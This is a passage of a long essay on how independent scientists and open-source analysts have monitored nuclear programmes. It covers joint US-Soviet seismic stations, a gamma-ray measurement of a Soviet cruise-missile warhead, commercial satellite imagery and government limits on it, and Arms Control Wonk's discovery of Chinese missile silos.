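The seismic project grew out of the same hunt for secret American tests. Cochran thought of putting seismometers around the Nevada Test Site but expected no foundation to pay for a project that monitored only the United States. A colleague suggested doing it in both countries. In Moscow, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had a similar idea. He and von Hippel organised a workshop there in May 1986, and on 28 May NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement to set up stations near both test sites. Velikhov signed before he had his superiors' permission, and Cochran says Velikhov never got full permission. After returning to New York, NRDC's delegation met with funders and raised half a million dollars from each of three foundations.

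When the Americans returned to Moscow in July with 20 tonnes of equipment, their hosts told them that they couldn't go near the test site. Cochran overcame this restriction with a memorandum, which Velikhov also signed, stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". This was an odd concession for a monitoring project. It made little difference at the time, because the moratorium meant there were no Soviet tests to record, but it shows how much the scientists depended on Soviet consent.

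American seismologists and colleagues from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth set up the first instruments at Karkaralinsk, in the hills of eastern Kazakhstan, on 9 July 1986. The Americans came from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and from universities in Nevada and Colorado. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes a network of three stations that formed a triangle around the Soviet nuclear test site, each some 200 to 300 kilometres from it. At each station, workers drilled a hole 70 to 100 metres into granite, where there is less noise from wind and traffic, for a sensitive seismometer. The equipment sampled the ground's motion 250 times a second.

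The team wanted this high sampling rate because explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves than earthquakes do. For example, a Norwegian record from September 1979 shows a distant earthquake at frequencies of 1.2 to 3.2 cycles a second and a sharp spike from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan at 3.2 to 5.2 cycles a second.

In September 1987 the partners set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes to calibrate the stations. Two minutes before one of the blasts, the seismograph's pen began to move, and many of those present thought someone had fired early. Holly Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, quickly recognised the signal as a distant earthquake, perhaps in the western Pacific. The explosion went off on schedule, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

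The American half of the project took longer. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let the Soviet seismologists into Nevada, so they had to choose their sites from documents. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, later made their visas conditional on attending a presentation at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method of measuring tests. CORRTEX times the shock wave with a cable in a hole beside the bomb, so it works only at a test that the host has announced and invited others to measure. The stations around the Nevada site began operating in early 1988.

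Amramina and Pilipenko report that three such stations could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, or 10 tonnes, and locate them to within 3 to 5 kilometres. The data also helped explain the alleged violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves lose less energy in the old, hard rock of Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so the same explosion produces waves more than twice as large at the same distance. Seismologists commonly assume that magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. Doubling the size of the waves adds 0.3 to the magnitude, which multiplies the apparent yield by $10^{0.3/0.75}$, or about 2.5. Applying a Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore give a yield of roughly 375 kilotons. After nuclear calibration shots in 1988, Soviet and American specialists concluded that the Soviet Union had never broken the limit at this site.

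Decoupling was harder to rule out. Opponents of a test ban claimed that setting off a bomb in a huge cavern could reduce the signal by a factor of 300. Trials gave a factor of about 60 in an American salt mine in 1966 and about 30 in a Soviet cavity in 1976. If a network can detect 10 tonnes, a factor of 300 would hide a test of 3 kilotons, while a factor of 60 would hide only 0.6 kilotons. The lower factor would not rule out cheating, because a government could also test far from the site that everyone was watching.

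### What the stations changed

The seismologists Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed said specialists had already known most of these results, including the difference between the two kinds of rock. The project mainly made it harder for politicians to pretend otherwise. This supports the case for independent experts, since the administration had ignored what specialists knew. It also means that the test-ban debate did not need better physics.

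The first political effect came within weeks. Christopher Paine, an aide to Congressman Edward Markey, had drafted a measure to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union kept to the same limit. Just before the vote, Paine set up a display about the Kazakh station in the lobby members crossed to enter the chamber. The House of Representatives passed the measure on 8 August 1986. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine recalls Perle saying angrily that American scientists were running around the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

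In a talk, von Hippel (2013) credited the stations with triggering this vote and ending Soviet opposition to monitoring on Soviet soil. He and Paine were both participants, and other factors also favoured the measure, including Gorbachev's year-old moratorium. The display may have won over some people who were undecided, but nobody can say how many.

The Senate did not agree for another six years. In the meantime, the administration accepted a slow series of negotiations, starting with better verification of the 1974 limit. In 1988 the two governments carried out their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which weapons scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Paine thinks the administration was trying to take control of the issue from outsiders and keep testing alive. He also says that seismology proved more accurate than CORRTEX in these experiments.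 Cochran has heard the same from seismologists but says he doesn't know whether it is true. Disputes over verification stalled ratification of the 1974 treaty until 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. A law of October 1992 halted American tests and required negotiations on a full ban. Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

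*The paradox of state strength* (2009) concludes that a transnational community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in shaping Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989, its members were freer to promote their policies in Moscow but had less effect, probably because one ally close to Gorbachev could be enough to change policy under the earlier system.

Velikhov also used the American visitors to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. In 1987 he took a group that included three congressmen to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Reagan administration said that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, and the Pentagon suspected that it was meant to guide interceptors in a battle. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and found that its wavelength was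 too long for that. But the radar's location did violate the treaty, and two years later the Soviet Union admitted the violation and began to tear the radar down. The visit was a fair test of the American government's claims, but Velikhov chose where the visitors went, and a government with something worse to hide would have taken them elsewhere.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

Cochran and Velikhov chose their next project on a flight back from Nevada in 1988. The two governments were arguing about ship-launched cruise missiles. Moscow wanted limits on the nuclear ones, but American negotiators replied that nobody could tell them apart from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. Detectors might help, because warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons. A Soviet academician claimed to be able to detect a warhead from kilometres away. The joint study group's paper, *Detecting Nuclear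 Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), put the range at tens of metres, and only without shielding.

Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide a warhead, over the strong objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed one of the Soviet weapons laboratories. The cruiser *Slava* anchored off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed missile in one of its 16 launch tubes. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) dates the measurements to 5 July 1989. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, which describes the foundation's grant for the trip, wrongly gives 1987.

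Cochran had recruited Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland and physicists from MIT, Stanford's accelerator laboratory and Brookhaven National Laboratory. Their main instrument was a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray precisely enough to identify the isotope that emitted it. One of the two they brought had broken on the journey. They placed the other on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The hosts allowed ten minutes for the measurement, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. According to Cochran (2011) in *The Black Sea Experiment*, he and Fetter added a few "setup and calibration periods" and collected data for 24 minutes.

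The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 further along the deck. Their energies revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the two main bomb materials. The team also found signs of uranium-232, which forms in reactors and does not occur in nature. The Soviet Union must therefore have enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel.

How far away could an inspector have stood? Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the greatest range at which a detector can raise an alarm is

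$$r_{\max} = r\sqrt{\frac{C-B}{C_{\min}-B}}$$

where $C$ is the count rate measured at distance $r$, $B$ is the background and $C_{\min}$ is the lowest rate that counts as an alarm. Fetter and colleagues estimated a background of 22 counts a second at the launch tubes, with $C = 393$ and $r = 0.73$ metres. If the background were the same everywhere on the ship, an inspector could treat a rise of 5 per cent as suspicious, and the range would be about 13 metres. But it varied by about a factor of two. An inspector who waited for the count to double would have to come within 3 metres. A larger detector would not help, since the uneven background would remain. Looking for the particular energies of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 extended the range above the warhead to about 4 metres.

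The Soviet teams had mixed results. A large detector on a ship alongside the *Slava* picked up natural radioactivity in the cruiser's steel but not the warhead, and another on shore detected nothing. Neutron detectors on helicopters had the best range, finding the warhead from about 70 metres. Although the demonstration was private, these helicopters were among the Soviet government's own national technical means. Cochran later learned at the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow laboratory that had built the detectors, that the Soviet Union had been using the helicopters to spy on American warships.

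The experiment did little to show that such a ban could be verified. A crew could fit enough tungsten into the gap around the missile to hide the warhead from a gamma detector, although an inspector allowed to look inside would notice it. Warheads could also be below deck or on shore. Cochran told Columbia University in 2026 that he had known beforehand that nobody could verify the removal of warheads from ships, and that he had used the debate as an opportunity to do some experiments. When he urged General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to bring naval weapons ashore, Powell replied in December 1989 that there was still no effective way to verify it. The government's scepticism was better founded on this question than it had been on testing. President Bush withdrew the weapons from surface ships in September 1991 and Gorbachev followed a week later, both without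 verification.

Officials had also worried that measurements would expose design secrets. Fetter and colleagues concluded that such inspections don't reveal detailed information about a warhead's design. Russian weapons scientists disagreed. Scientists at Livermore adjusted American designs from a library until they found the best match for the published data. Cochran heard that they had identified the warhead as a two-stage weapon that burned highly enriched uranium. He considers this harmless to Soviet security, but it is more than readers of the paper would have expected. Later experimenters have been more careful. Glaser describes a trial inspection in Switzerland in 2023, in which a United Nations research institute used radiation detectors to help confirm that a former military site held no nuclear weapons. The team recorded no energy spectra and stored no data.

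Outside scientists had more success on the dismantling of warheads. In 1988 a Reagan administration official told senators that verifying the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive. The joint study group worked out a less intrusive method, and Congress ordered the Department of Energy to do its own study. The department did not dispute the method but questioned its value when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Fetter then showed that inspectors could estimate how much plutonium a reactor had ever made from changes in trace elements in its graphite, which would let them check a country's declared total. An American national laboratory tested this technique and found it accurate, though no arms agreement has yet used it. Under President Clinton, the government accepted that inspectors could verify dismantlement.

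### From arsenals to proliferation

Independent scientists lost much of this work because it had succeeded. The US Air Force began paying for the seismic programme. American and Russian weapons laboratories started dealing with each other directly, and Cochran says that NRDC was no longer needed. During the 1990s, FAS's satellite-image project and a Princeton study of Russian warhead storage continued the older focus on arsenals. But the arsenals were shrinking, and Iraq and North Korea seemed more urgent. The new research groups concentrated on the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

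William Potter, a specialist on Soviet nuclear policy, founded CNS in 1989 at a graduate school in Monterey that was known for teaching languages. He wanted to train people to work against the spread of nuclear weapons and give them better information. His staff and students read newspapers, trade journals and official documents in the original languages, and built databases of who was selling nuclear technology to whom. The centre typically produces country profiles and database entries, with their sources. In 1993 it started a journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*.

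David Albright, a physicist who had worked at FAS, founded the Institute in 1993. His methods were closest to those of the *Databook*. He and two colleagues based in Britain had just published a country-by-country inventory of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Institute typically publishes short technical reports to inform the public and policymakers about secret or worrying nuclear programmes. When the IAEA publishes new figures on Iran, for example, the Institute's staff use the amount of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges to calculate how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

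Joel Wit, a former State Department official who worked on the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, started 38 North in 2010 with Jenny Town, a Korea specialist. A Johns Hopkins University school in Washington hosted it at first but later gave it up. Wit and Town wanted a better-informed debate about a country that few Americans had visited. They published commentary by people who had negotiated with North Korea or been inside its facilities, and comparisons of satellite images of the same place on different dates. A typical article shows the Yongbyon nuclear complex from above, with labels pointing to steam, vehicles or a discharge of warm water that may mean the reactor is running.

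All three groups mostly study other countries' programmes, which changed the work more than their founders may have intended. NRDC could sue the Department of Energy, ask for documents or find an ally in Congress, but none of these methods works on North Korea. The US government has also published figures that let anyone check the *Notebook*, whereas North Korea has never published a warhead count, so an estimate of its arsenal can stay wrong for decades, as estimates of the Soviet arsenal did. The *Databook* gave Americans information that their government preferred not to discuss, while a report on a suspicious building in Iran often supports what the US government is already saying. This is one reason outside analysts are accused of watching only one side.

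Analysts who study a foreign nuclear programme can also check their own government's claims about it. In September 2002 the Bush administration cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes as evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges. Albright's Institute publicised the doubts of American centrifuge experts, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The experts were right, but the United States invaded Iraq six months later.

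## Commercial satellite images and the case for monitoring by the public

The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 needed Soviet consent for every instrument, but anyone can buy a satellite picture of a nuclear site without asking the country that owns the site. Many analysts therefore claim that commercial satellite images ended states' monopoly on watching each other and gave the public a modest version of national technical means. Some writers call this public technical means.

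According to NTI, early studies of commercial imagery predicted that the superpowers would no longer be able to control the story told about their own programmes. The same studies cautioned that images come without labels, so trained people have to interpret them. They also predicted that analysts would make mistakes and always need other evidence, and that cost and delay would remain a problem.

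### Chernobyl, Russian film and Corona

In 1972 the United States launched Landsat-1, the first satellite whose pictures the public could obtain. Its ground resolution, the width on the ground of one pixel, was 80 metres, which made it essentially useless for checking compliance with a treaty. France's SPOT-1, launched in February 1986, was the first commercial satellite sharp enough to help, with a resolution of 10 metres.

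Two months later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and at first Moscow released only a few sentences about it. News organisations used pictures from SPOT-1 and Landsat-5, which had a resolution of 30 metres. These pictures gave the public its first visible evidence of the disaster, and NTI says they profoundly influenced public opinion and the international response. NTI may overstate their influence, since Swedish instruments had already detected the fallout, which pushed the Soviet government into admitting the accident. Still, people outside government could now see a site that the Soviet Union had closed to them.

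After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian agents began selling pictures from its spy satellites, some with a resolution of about 2 metres. American companies wanted to compete. Since 1992 every American operator has needed a government licence, which includes a power called shutter control that lets the government order a company to withhold pictures on grounds of national security, as CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains. In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a policy that opened the way for companies to sell pictures with a resolution as fine as 1 metre.

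In 1995 President Clinton also declassified more than 800,000 pictures from Corona and two related spy-satellite programmes, most of them from the 1960s and early 1970s. The best had a resolution of about 2 metres. The pictures were too old to reveal current cheating, but they gave outsiders a baseline for checking, for example, whether an odd building in a new picture was already there in 1970. By the late 1990s Microsoft's TerraServer website was also putting aerial and satellite pictures online. The Princeton study of Russian warhead storage used these newly available sources to estimate how many warheads the storage sites could hold.

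Governments had paid for nearly all of these cameras. The public could see more because governments had decided to sell or release pictures, and they can reverse that decision.

### What resolution buys

Suppose an analyst wants to know about a building 25 metres square. If $L$ is the length of one side and $r$ is the ground resolution, the number of pixels covering the roof is

$$N = \left(\frac{L}{r}\right)^2$$

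Halving the pixel width therefore quadruples the number of pixels. The table gives the results for this building and for a parked car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide.

| Ground resolution | Pixels on the roof | Pixels on the car | What an analyst can usually make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | 0.1 | Cleared ground, a new road, a patch that may be a building |
| 3 m | 69 | 0.9 | A separate building, and roughly when it appeared |
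| 1 m | 625 | 8 | The building's outline, the layout of the site, vehicles as small blobs |
| 0.3 m | 6,900 | 90 | Large vents and cooling units on the roof, cars as distinct from lorries |

Large objects are easier to identify. NTI illustrates this with a B-52 bomber, which has a wingspan of about 56 metres. At a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, the wings span five or six pixels, and someone who didn't already know it was an aircraft might not recognise it. At 25 centimetres per pixel, they span 224 pixels.

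Resolution also affects measurements of height. On flat ground, a building that casts a shadow of length $s$ when the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon has a height of $h = s\tan\theta$. If the shadow is 20 metres long and the sun is at 40 degrees, the building is about 17 metres high. If the analyst misjudges the end of this shadow by one pixel, the height is wrong by about 8 metres in a SPOT-1 picture, but by 25 centimetres in a picture with a resolution of 0.3 metres. Height helps analysts distinguish a reactor building, which needs room for the vessel and the crane above it, from a centrifuge hall, which can be low.

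Even a sharp satellite image of a building shows only its roof. Analysts try to infer what happens inside from the surroundings, such as power lines, cooling equipment, fences and traffic, but a car parts factory may need all of these too. Images cannot show whether the machines inside are centrifuges, whether they are switched on, or how far they have enriched uranium. The IAEA buys commercial satellite images, but it still asked to enter the tunnels at Isfahan.

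According to NTI, some states and companies have responded to commercial satellites with camouflage and deception. NTI also found that misinterpretations became more common as the images spread, particularly among poorly trained analysts.

### Ikonos and the North Korean launch site

In September 1999, the Colorado company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of 1 metre. Public Eye, the satellite-image programme at FAS, gave Ikonos its first big test as a tool for the public. Its director, John Pike, planned to buy pictures of about a dozen nuclear and missile sites, including some in India and Pakistan.

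Pike started with the base from which North Korea had fired a missile over Japan in August 1998. Advocates of an American missile defence system often cited North Korean missiles as a reason to build one. American spy satellites had watched the base closely, but the government published nothing from them, and the Russian pictures on sale were crude. Ikonos photographed the base on 1 November 1999. FAS bought the pictures at the retail price of $2,000 and put them on its website with an analysis in January 2000. NOVA's *Spy Photos* calls this the first time a non-governmental organisation used high-resolution commercial imagery to examine a site that worried American intelligence.

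Many features of the site could be measured at 1-metre resolution. Pike (2000) identified what seemed to be a blockhouse, about 6 metres by 13, some 100 metres from the launch pedestal. A conduit 65 metres long and 1 to 2 metres wide connected it to the pad. He could not tell what several small structures nearby were for.

Pike's main argument was that FAS had found no railway, paved roads, fuel tanks or staff housing at the base, all of which a major long-range missile programme would need (Broad, 2000, *Spy Photos of Korea Missile Site Bring Dispute*). He called the base "the mouse that roared" and concluded that it could not support the long series of tests a country needs to perfect a missile.

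Arguing from absence is risky because the missing thing may be elsewhere or look like something ordinary. FAS (2000) partly addressed this problem by examining nearby farming villages. It could not rule out that the missile crews used local houses, but it saw no changes to the villages that suggested they did.

Critics mostly accepted the description of the base and attacked the conclusion. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who ran a conservative policy group, told Broad that he would have been surprised by anything grander, since North Korea could not even feed its people. He thought that a crude missile could still do great harm, and that only government analysts with the full range of intelligence could judge the threat, including any help from China and Russia. *Commercial Images Detail North Korean Missile Site* (Anselmo, 2000) reports a similar argument from James Woolsey, a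 former director of the CIA. He argued that a country that wants to blackmail Japan or the United States needs only a missile that can hit a large area, and that North Korea had long hidden buildings and equipment underground.

Furniss argued in *Flight International* that American spy satellites must have shown the same modest base for years, so officials had known how little was there while they publicly described the threat as grave. This is a good reason to want public pictures, but it doesn't show that officials lied. They could have believed, like Gaffney, that a primitive base was enough to pose a threat.

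Later events supported Pike's view of the base more than his view of the threat. In 2006 North Korea launched a larger missile from the same site, and it failed within a minute. But in 2017 the country tested missiles that had enough range to reach the American mainland, using vehicles to carry them to launch points elsewhere. The picture was good evidence about one launch site, but it was a poor guide to what North Korea would eventually be able to build. Woolsey's objection was the best made at the time because it identified this limitation.

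The pictures let more people take part in the argument. Officials had previously been able to ask for trust on the subject, but Gaffney and Woolsey had to answer evidence that any reader could look at. Sites in the United States were open to the same scrutiny, and Anselmo reported that Space Imaging had already received requests for pictures of Area 51, the secret air base in Nevada.

### Free globes and daily pictures

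Google Earth, released in 2005, made satellite images free for casual users. Anyone with a computer could zoom in on a nuclear site and send the coordinates to someone who might recognise it, and online groups of enthusiasts soon made discoveries this way. By 2014 people had downloaded virtual globes such as Google Earth more than 1.2 billion times. However, the images are a patchwork, and some are years old. Users cannot request new ones, so Google Earth is better for finding a site than for monitoring it.

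Commercial satellite images kept getting sharper. By 2014 several satellites offered a resolution of 50 centimetres, the sharpest that the US government then let American companies sell to the public. The government relaxed the limit to 25 centimetres that summer, and the WorldView-3 satellite launched in August with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

In the 2010s, Planet Labs, a company in San Francisco, launched large numbers of small, cheap satellites called Doves. They have a resolution of about 3 metres, and since 2017 they have photographed most of the earth's land every day. A smaller fleet called SkySat takes sharper pictures, at about 50 centimetres, of places that customers choose.

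Frequent pictures can be more useful than sharp ones. Suppose a country puts up a temporary shelter 25 metres square over an excavation and removes it after a week. An analyst who buys one clear picture a month has about a 23 per cent chance of catching it. If the analyst gets a picture every day and cloud hides the site at random on half the days, the chance of a clear view is $1-0.5^7$, or over 99 per cent. In practice, cloudy days come in runs, so the true figure would be lower. The shelter would cover only 69 pixels in a Dove picture, but that is enough for the analyst to know when to order a sharper one.

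### What an outside analyst can get in 2026

Many satellite images are free. The European Union's Copernicus programme gives away images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a resolution of 10 metres and pass over the same place every few days, and radar data from Sentinel-1, which works at night and through cloud. Landsat images are also free, but the Trump administration has defunded NASA's next Landsat mission and told the agency to study handing the job to companies.

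High-resolution satellite images cost less than they once did. Airbus, the European aerospace company, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, according to CJR. FAS paid $2,000 in 2000, although the two purchases may not cover the same area. Resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer images from many countries' satellites, and an analyst can often order an existing image instead of paying for a new one.

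Suppliers also vet customers for their knowledge, skills and accountability, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it favours established research centres over a newcomer in a country with no record in the field.

### Suppliers with governments as their largest customers

The most serious objection to the claim is that the public depends on companies that depend on governments. Michigan Public (2023) noted that governments and defence agencies are often the biggest buyers of commercial satellite images. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by the Israeli news site MigNews (2026), found that American defence and intelligence work provides as much as 59 per cent of some operators' revenue. Such companies have good reason to agree to informal requests from a government.

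The US government has never formally used shutter control, but it has limited access to images in other ways. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. A 1996 law also bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel that are sharper than those available from other countries. Until 2020 regulators set the limit at 2 metres. At that resolution, the 25-metre building would have covered about 156 pixels if it stood at Dimona, whereas the same companies could sell a picture showing it with 2,500 pixels or more if it stood in Iran.

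The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 led to much wider restrictions. Planet started delaying pictures of the region on 6 March, and on 4 April it said it would withhold them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported that Planet was complying with a request the US government had made to all suppliers. Vantor, the other large American supplier, said it was following its own policies in limiting who could order new pictures or buy old ones (CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*). Planet later restored access to roughly 250,000 pictures taken from 9 March onwards, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). By October the zones without high-resolution deliveries had shrunk significantly, according to the reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*.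 In late November access to Planet's pictures of the Middle East was still only partly restored (Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026).

The US government asked suppliers to withhold pictures of a war in which it was fighting. Some delay made military sense, since an enemy can use a recent picture to choose targets. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from American companies, and Iran had its own satellite sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at CNS, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite delay did. He suspected that what outsiders had found had embarrassed the government. Early in the war, journalists had used commercial pictures to show that the United States had probably bombed a school, killing 175 people.

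How much a delay harms nuclear monitoring depends on what analysts are watching. An analyst tracking reactor construction loses little by waiting two weeks. Lorries at a tunnel entrance may be gone in an hour, but a picture taken that day is still useful if the company eventually releases it. Planet's July release filled some gaps in the historical record this way, but it came too late for anyone who had needed to question an official statement in April.

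Outsiders found substitutes. Iran published satellite pictures of damage to American bases, and *The Washington Post* checked them against older Planet pictures and blurrier ones from Copernicus. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped covering. He doubted that the restrictions worked, because adversaries could still buy pictures while journalists and aid groups lost access.

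This supports the claim that no single government can now block public access to satellite images, but it is less reassuring for analysts at American research centres. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images, and few American centres would risk buying from a sanctioned company. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could give officials more influence over what those companies sell.

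Common Space, a non-profit group, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian workers without government money, and is looking for a jurisdiction outside American control. Some government will still have authority over the satellite, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise private activities in space. The public is probably best protected by having many suppliers in countries that disagree with one another, so that people can still buy an image elsewhere if one government wants to suppress it.

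## Arms Control Wonk and the case for open, networked analysis

Anyone can now buy a picture of a closed nuclear site, but understanding it may take a reactor engineer, a photo interpreter and someone who reads Korean. An intelligence agency employs all three. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's nuclear forces, and Melissa Hanham, who worked with him at CNS, are among those who think the internet can bring such people together without an agency. They argue that people with different skills, who disagree in public and show their evidence, can rival a closed organisation on some questions. PolicyEd's *How Open-Source Information Is Changing Intelligence* goes further, saying that ordinary citizens sometimes do the work better than governments, though it also warns that a wise crowd can easily become a mob.

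A crowd could help by including the one person who recognises an object, or by producing so many judgments that individual mistakes cancel out. Most of the community's successes have come from finding that one person.

### The blog and its commenters

Lewis started the blog Arms Control Wonk in 2004 and had published 2,082 posts there by late 2026. Other specialists also wrote for it, including Geoff Forden, a physicist and former UN weapons inspector, who explained in 2008 how to work out a building's height from its shadow in Google Earth. Readers did much of the analysis in the comments. The site never verified commenters' identities, as Arms Control Wonk (2015) acknowledged, so other readers had to judge a claim mainly by the evidence provided.

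Their best-known puzzle was a square building near the Euphrates in Syria, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in September 2007. The Institute worked out its location. According to the political blog emptywheel (2008), a commenter asked in October whether a building with a large concrete cylinder inside could be anything other than a reactor.

Readers made progress on smaller questions. One reader, John Hogan, used old satellite images to show that construction had begun between 26 May 2001 and 8 September 2002, according to Arms Control Wonk's *ACW Readers Rock the Box* (2007). If a building is missing from one image and present in the next, work on it started in between, so the precision depends on how often a satellite photographed the place. Here the gap was 67 weeks. Other readers looked for holiday photographs of the area. Searching for the German spelling of a nearby place name, Halabiye,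 gave the best results, and a reader with unusual language skills found a Japanese tourist's picture that just missed the site.

These photographs weakened one argument for a secret reactor, that the site was remote. In a November post, Lewis (2007) pointed out that one photographer had stood on a bridge less than a mile away. He thought the reactor theory had a good deal in its favor, but that the location did not support it.

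Lewis (2007) had been more sceptical in October, when he suspected that the White House was keeping the Israeli intelligence from most American analysts because they had already looked at the building and would not support the claim. He was right that they had looked. CIA director Michael Hayden said in remarks reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2008) that his analysts had marked the building as suspicious from images. But a report from a foreign partner first identified it as a reactor similar to one in North Korea. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

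The commenters could therefore compete with the CIA in determining where the building was and when work on it began, but not what was inside, which even the CIA first learned from someone else. But Hayden said that the large cooling pipes Syria laid to the river in spring 2007 would soon have revealed the reactor.

The argument continued on the blog long after the CIA had made its case in public. A critic named Abushady compared the height of the Syrian building with that of the North Korean reactor, which he put at 50 metres. Arms Control Wonk (2009) replied that his figure might include a chimney that the Syrian building lacked, and asked readers for a better figure. The missing chimney had been a puzzle on the blog until the Institute published a study of how Syria had disguised the building (Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack*, 2008).

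### From comment threads to podcasts

Much of this discussion later moved to Twitter, where an analyst can post an annotated image and get replies within minutes. But a correction on Twitter may never reach the people who saw the original mistake, whereas a comment thread kept the claim, the objection and the evidence on one page. In 2014 Lewis also started *The Arms Control Wonk Podcast* with Aaron Stein, another arms control specialist. It had reached 326 episodes by 2026.

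The blog is still running, and its rebuilt website holds every post and episode since 2004. Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence* collects 13 of them on methods, such as how to measure a launch tower or extract the time and camera type from a photograph's file. One episode from 2015 covers two then-recent cases in which open-source analysis went badly wrong.

The core of the network now looks more like an ordinary research team. In July 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) announced that Lewis would lead a new arms control programme there. Four of his colleagues joined the full-time staff. Stein is the institute's president, and the group has worked together for more than a decade. That January, Arms Control Wonk had described how the team found where in Belarus Russia had deployed its Oreshnik missile. Outside tips still help. Arms Control Wonk's *The 700 Club*,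 a post about a new underground site that Iran is digging north of Isfahan, credits a Twitter user with spotting the site first.

### How an analyst found 120 missile silos

*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) presented the community's most famous discovery. Decker Eveleth had found about 120 intercontinental missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of Gansu province. The year before, the Pentagon had estimated that China had around 100 intercontinental missiles in total.

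The search began with the broad question of where China keeps its missiles. Eveleth and Lewis had been compiling a list of the units and bases of China's missile force. Since 2018 the Pentagon had been reporting that China seemed to be considering silos for its new DF-41 missile, but those reports did not lead anyone to Yumen.

Eveleth knew what a Chinese silo looked like during construction because other analysts had already published examples. At a training area near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, builders had put large shelters over their work. But the Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* reported that satellite images from 2019 showed semicircular objects in the open that might be sections of a silo wall. An analyst who saw the same kind of shelter elsewhere could then guess what was under it.

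Eveleth searched the wider but coarser images from Planet's Dove satellites because high-resolution images were impractical for the search. Each high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, and China has an area of roughly 3.7 million, so one full set would take more than 120,000 images. The shelters were about 70 metres wide, according to Shephard Media's *What’s the reason behind China’s ICBM silo building spree?*, or about 23 of the Doves' 3-metre pixels. The search still took weeks (Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos*, 2021).

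The shelters were spread over about 700 square miles, each roughly 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. Trenches, presumably for communication cables, connected groups of ten to what may have been underground launch centres. American Minuteman missiles are also grouped ten to a launch centre. At some sites, images taken before the shelter went up showed a round pit.

Chinese media and others suggested that the site was a wind farm. This was plausible, because turbines also stand in regular patterns on round foundations with cables between them. The shelters are harder to explain, because nobody needs to hide the foundations of a wind turbine and these shelters matched the ones at Jilantai.

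It was harder to tell how many missiles the silos would hold. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which ones to attack. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was copying this "shell game", partly because the layout resembled the American plan more than it did other Chinese bases. Eveleth was neutral. At the American ratio of 23 shelters per missile, 120 silos would hold only about five missiles. The images were therefore consistent with either about five new missiles or 120, and Lewis and Eveleth said in the post that they disagreed.

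They also corrected their earlier statement that construction began after February 2021. Older images showed that it began in March 2020, although most of the work came later. Lendon reported for CNN that they had compared new images with ones from the previous four months, which may be why they missed the earlier work. The error shows why the date of the oldest image matters, but it isn't evidence that a crowd catches mistakes, because they found it themselves by looking again.

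### New to the public, or new to everyone?

Other analysts soon found two more silo fields.

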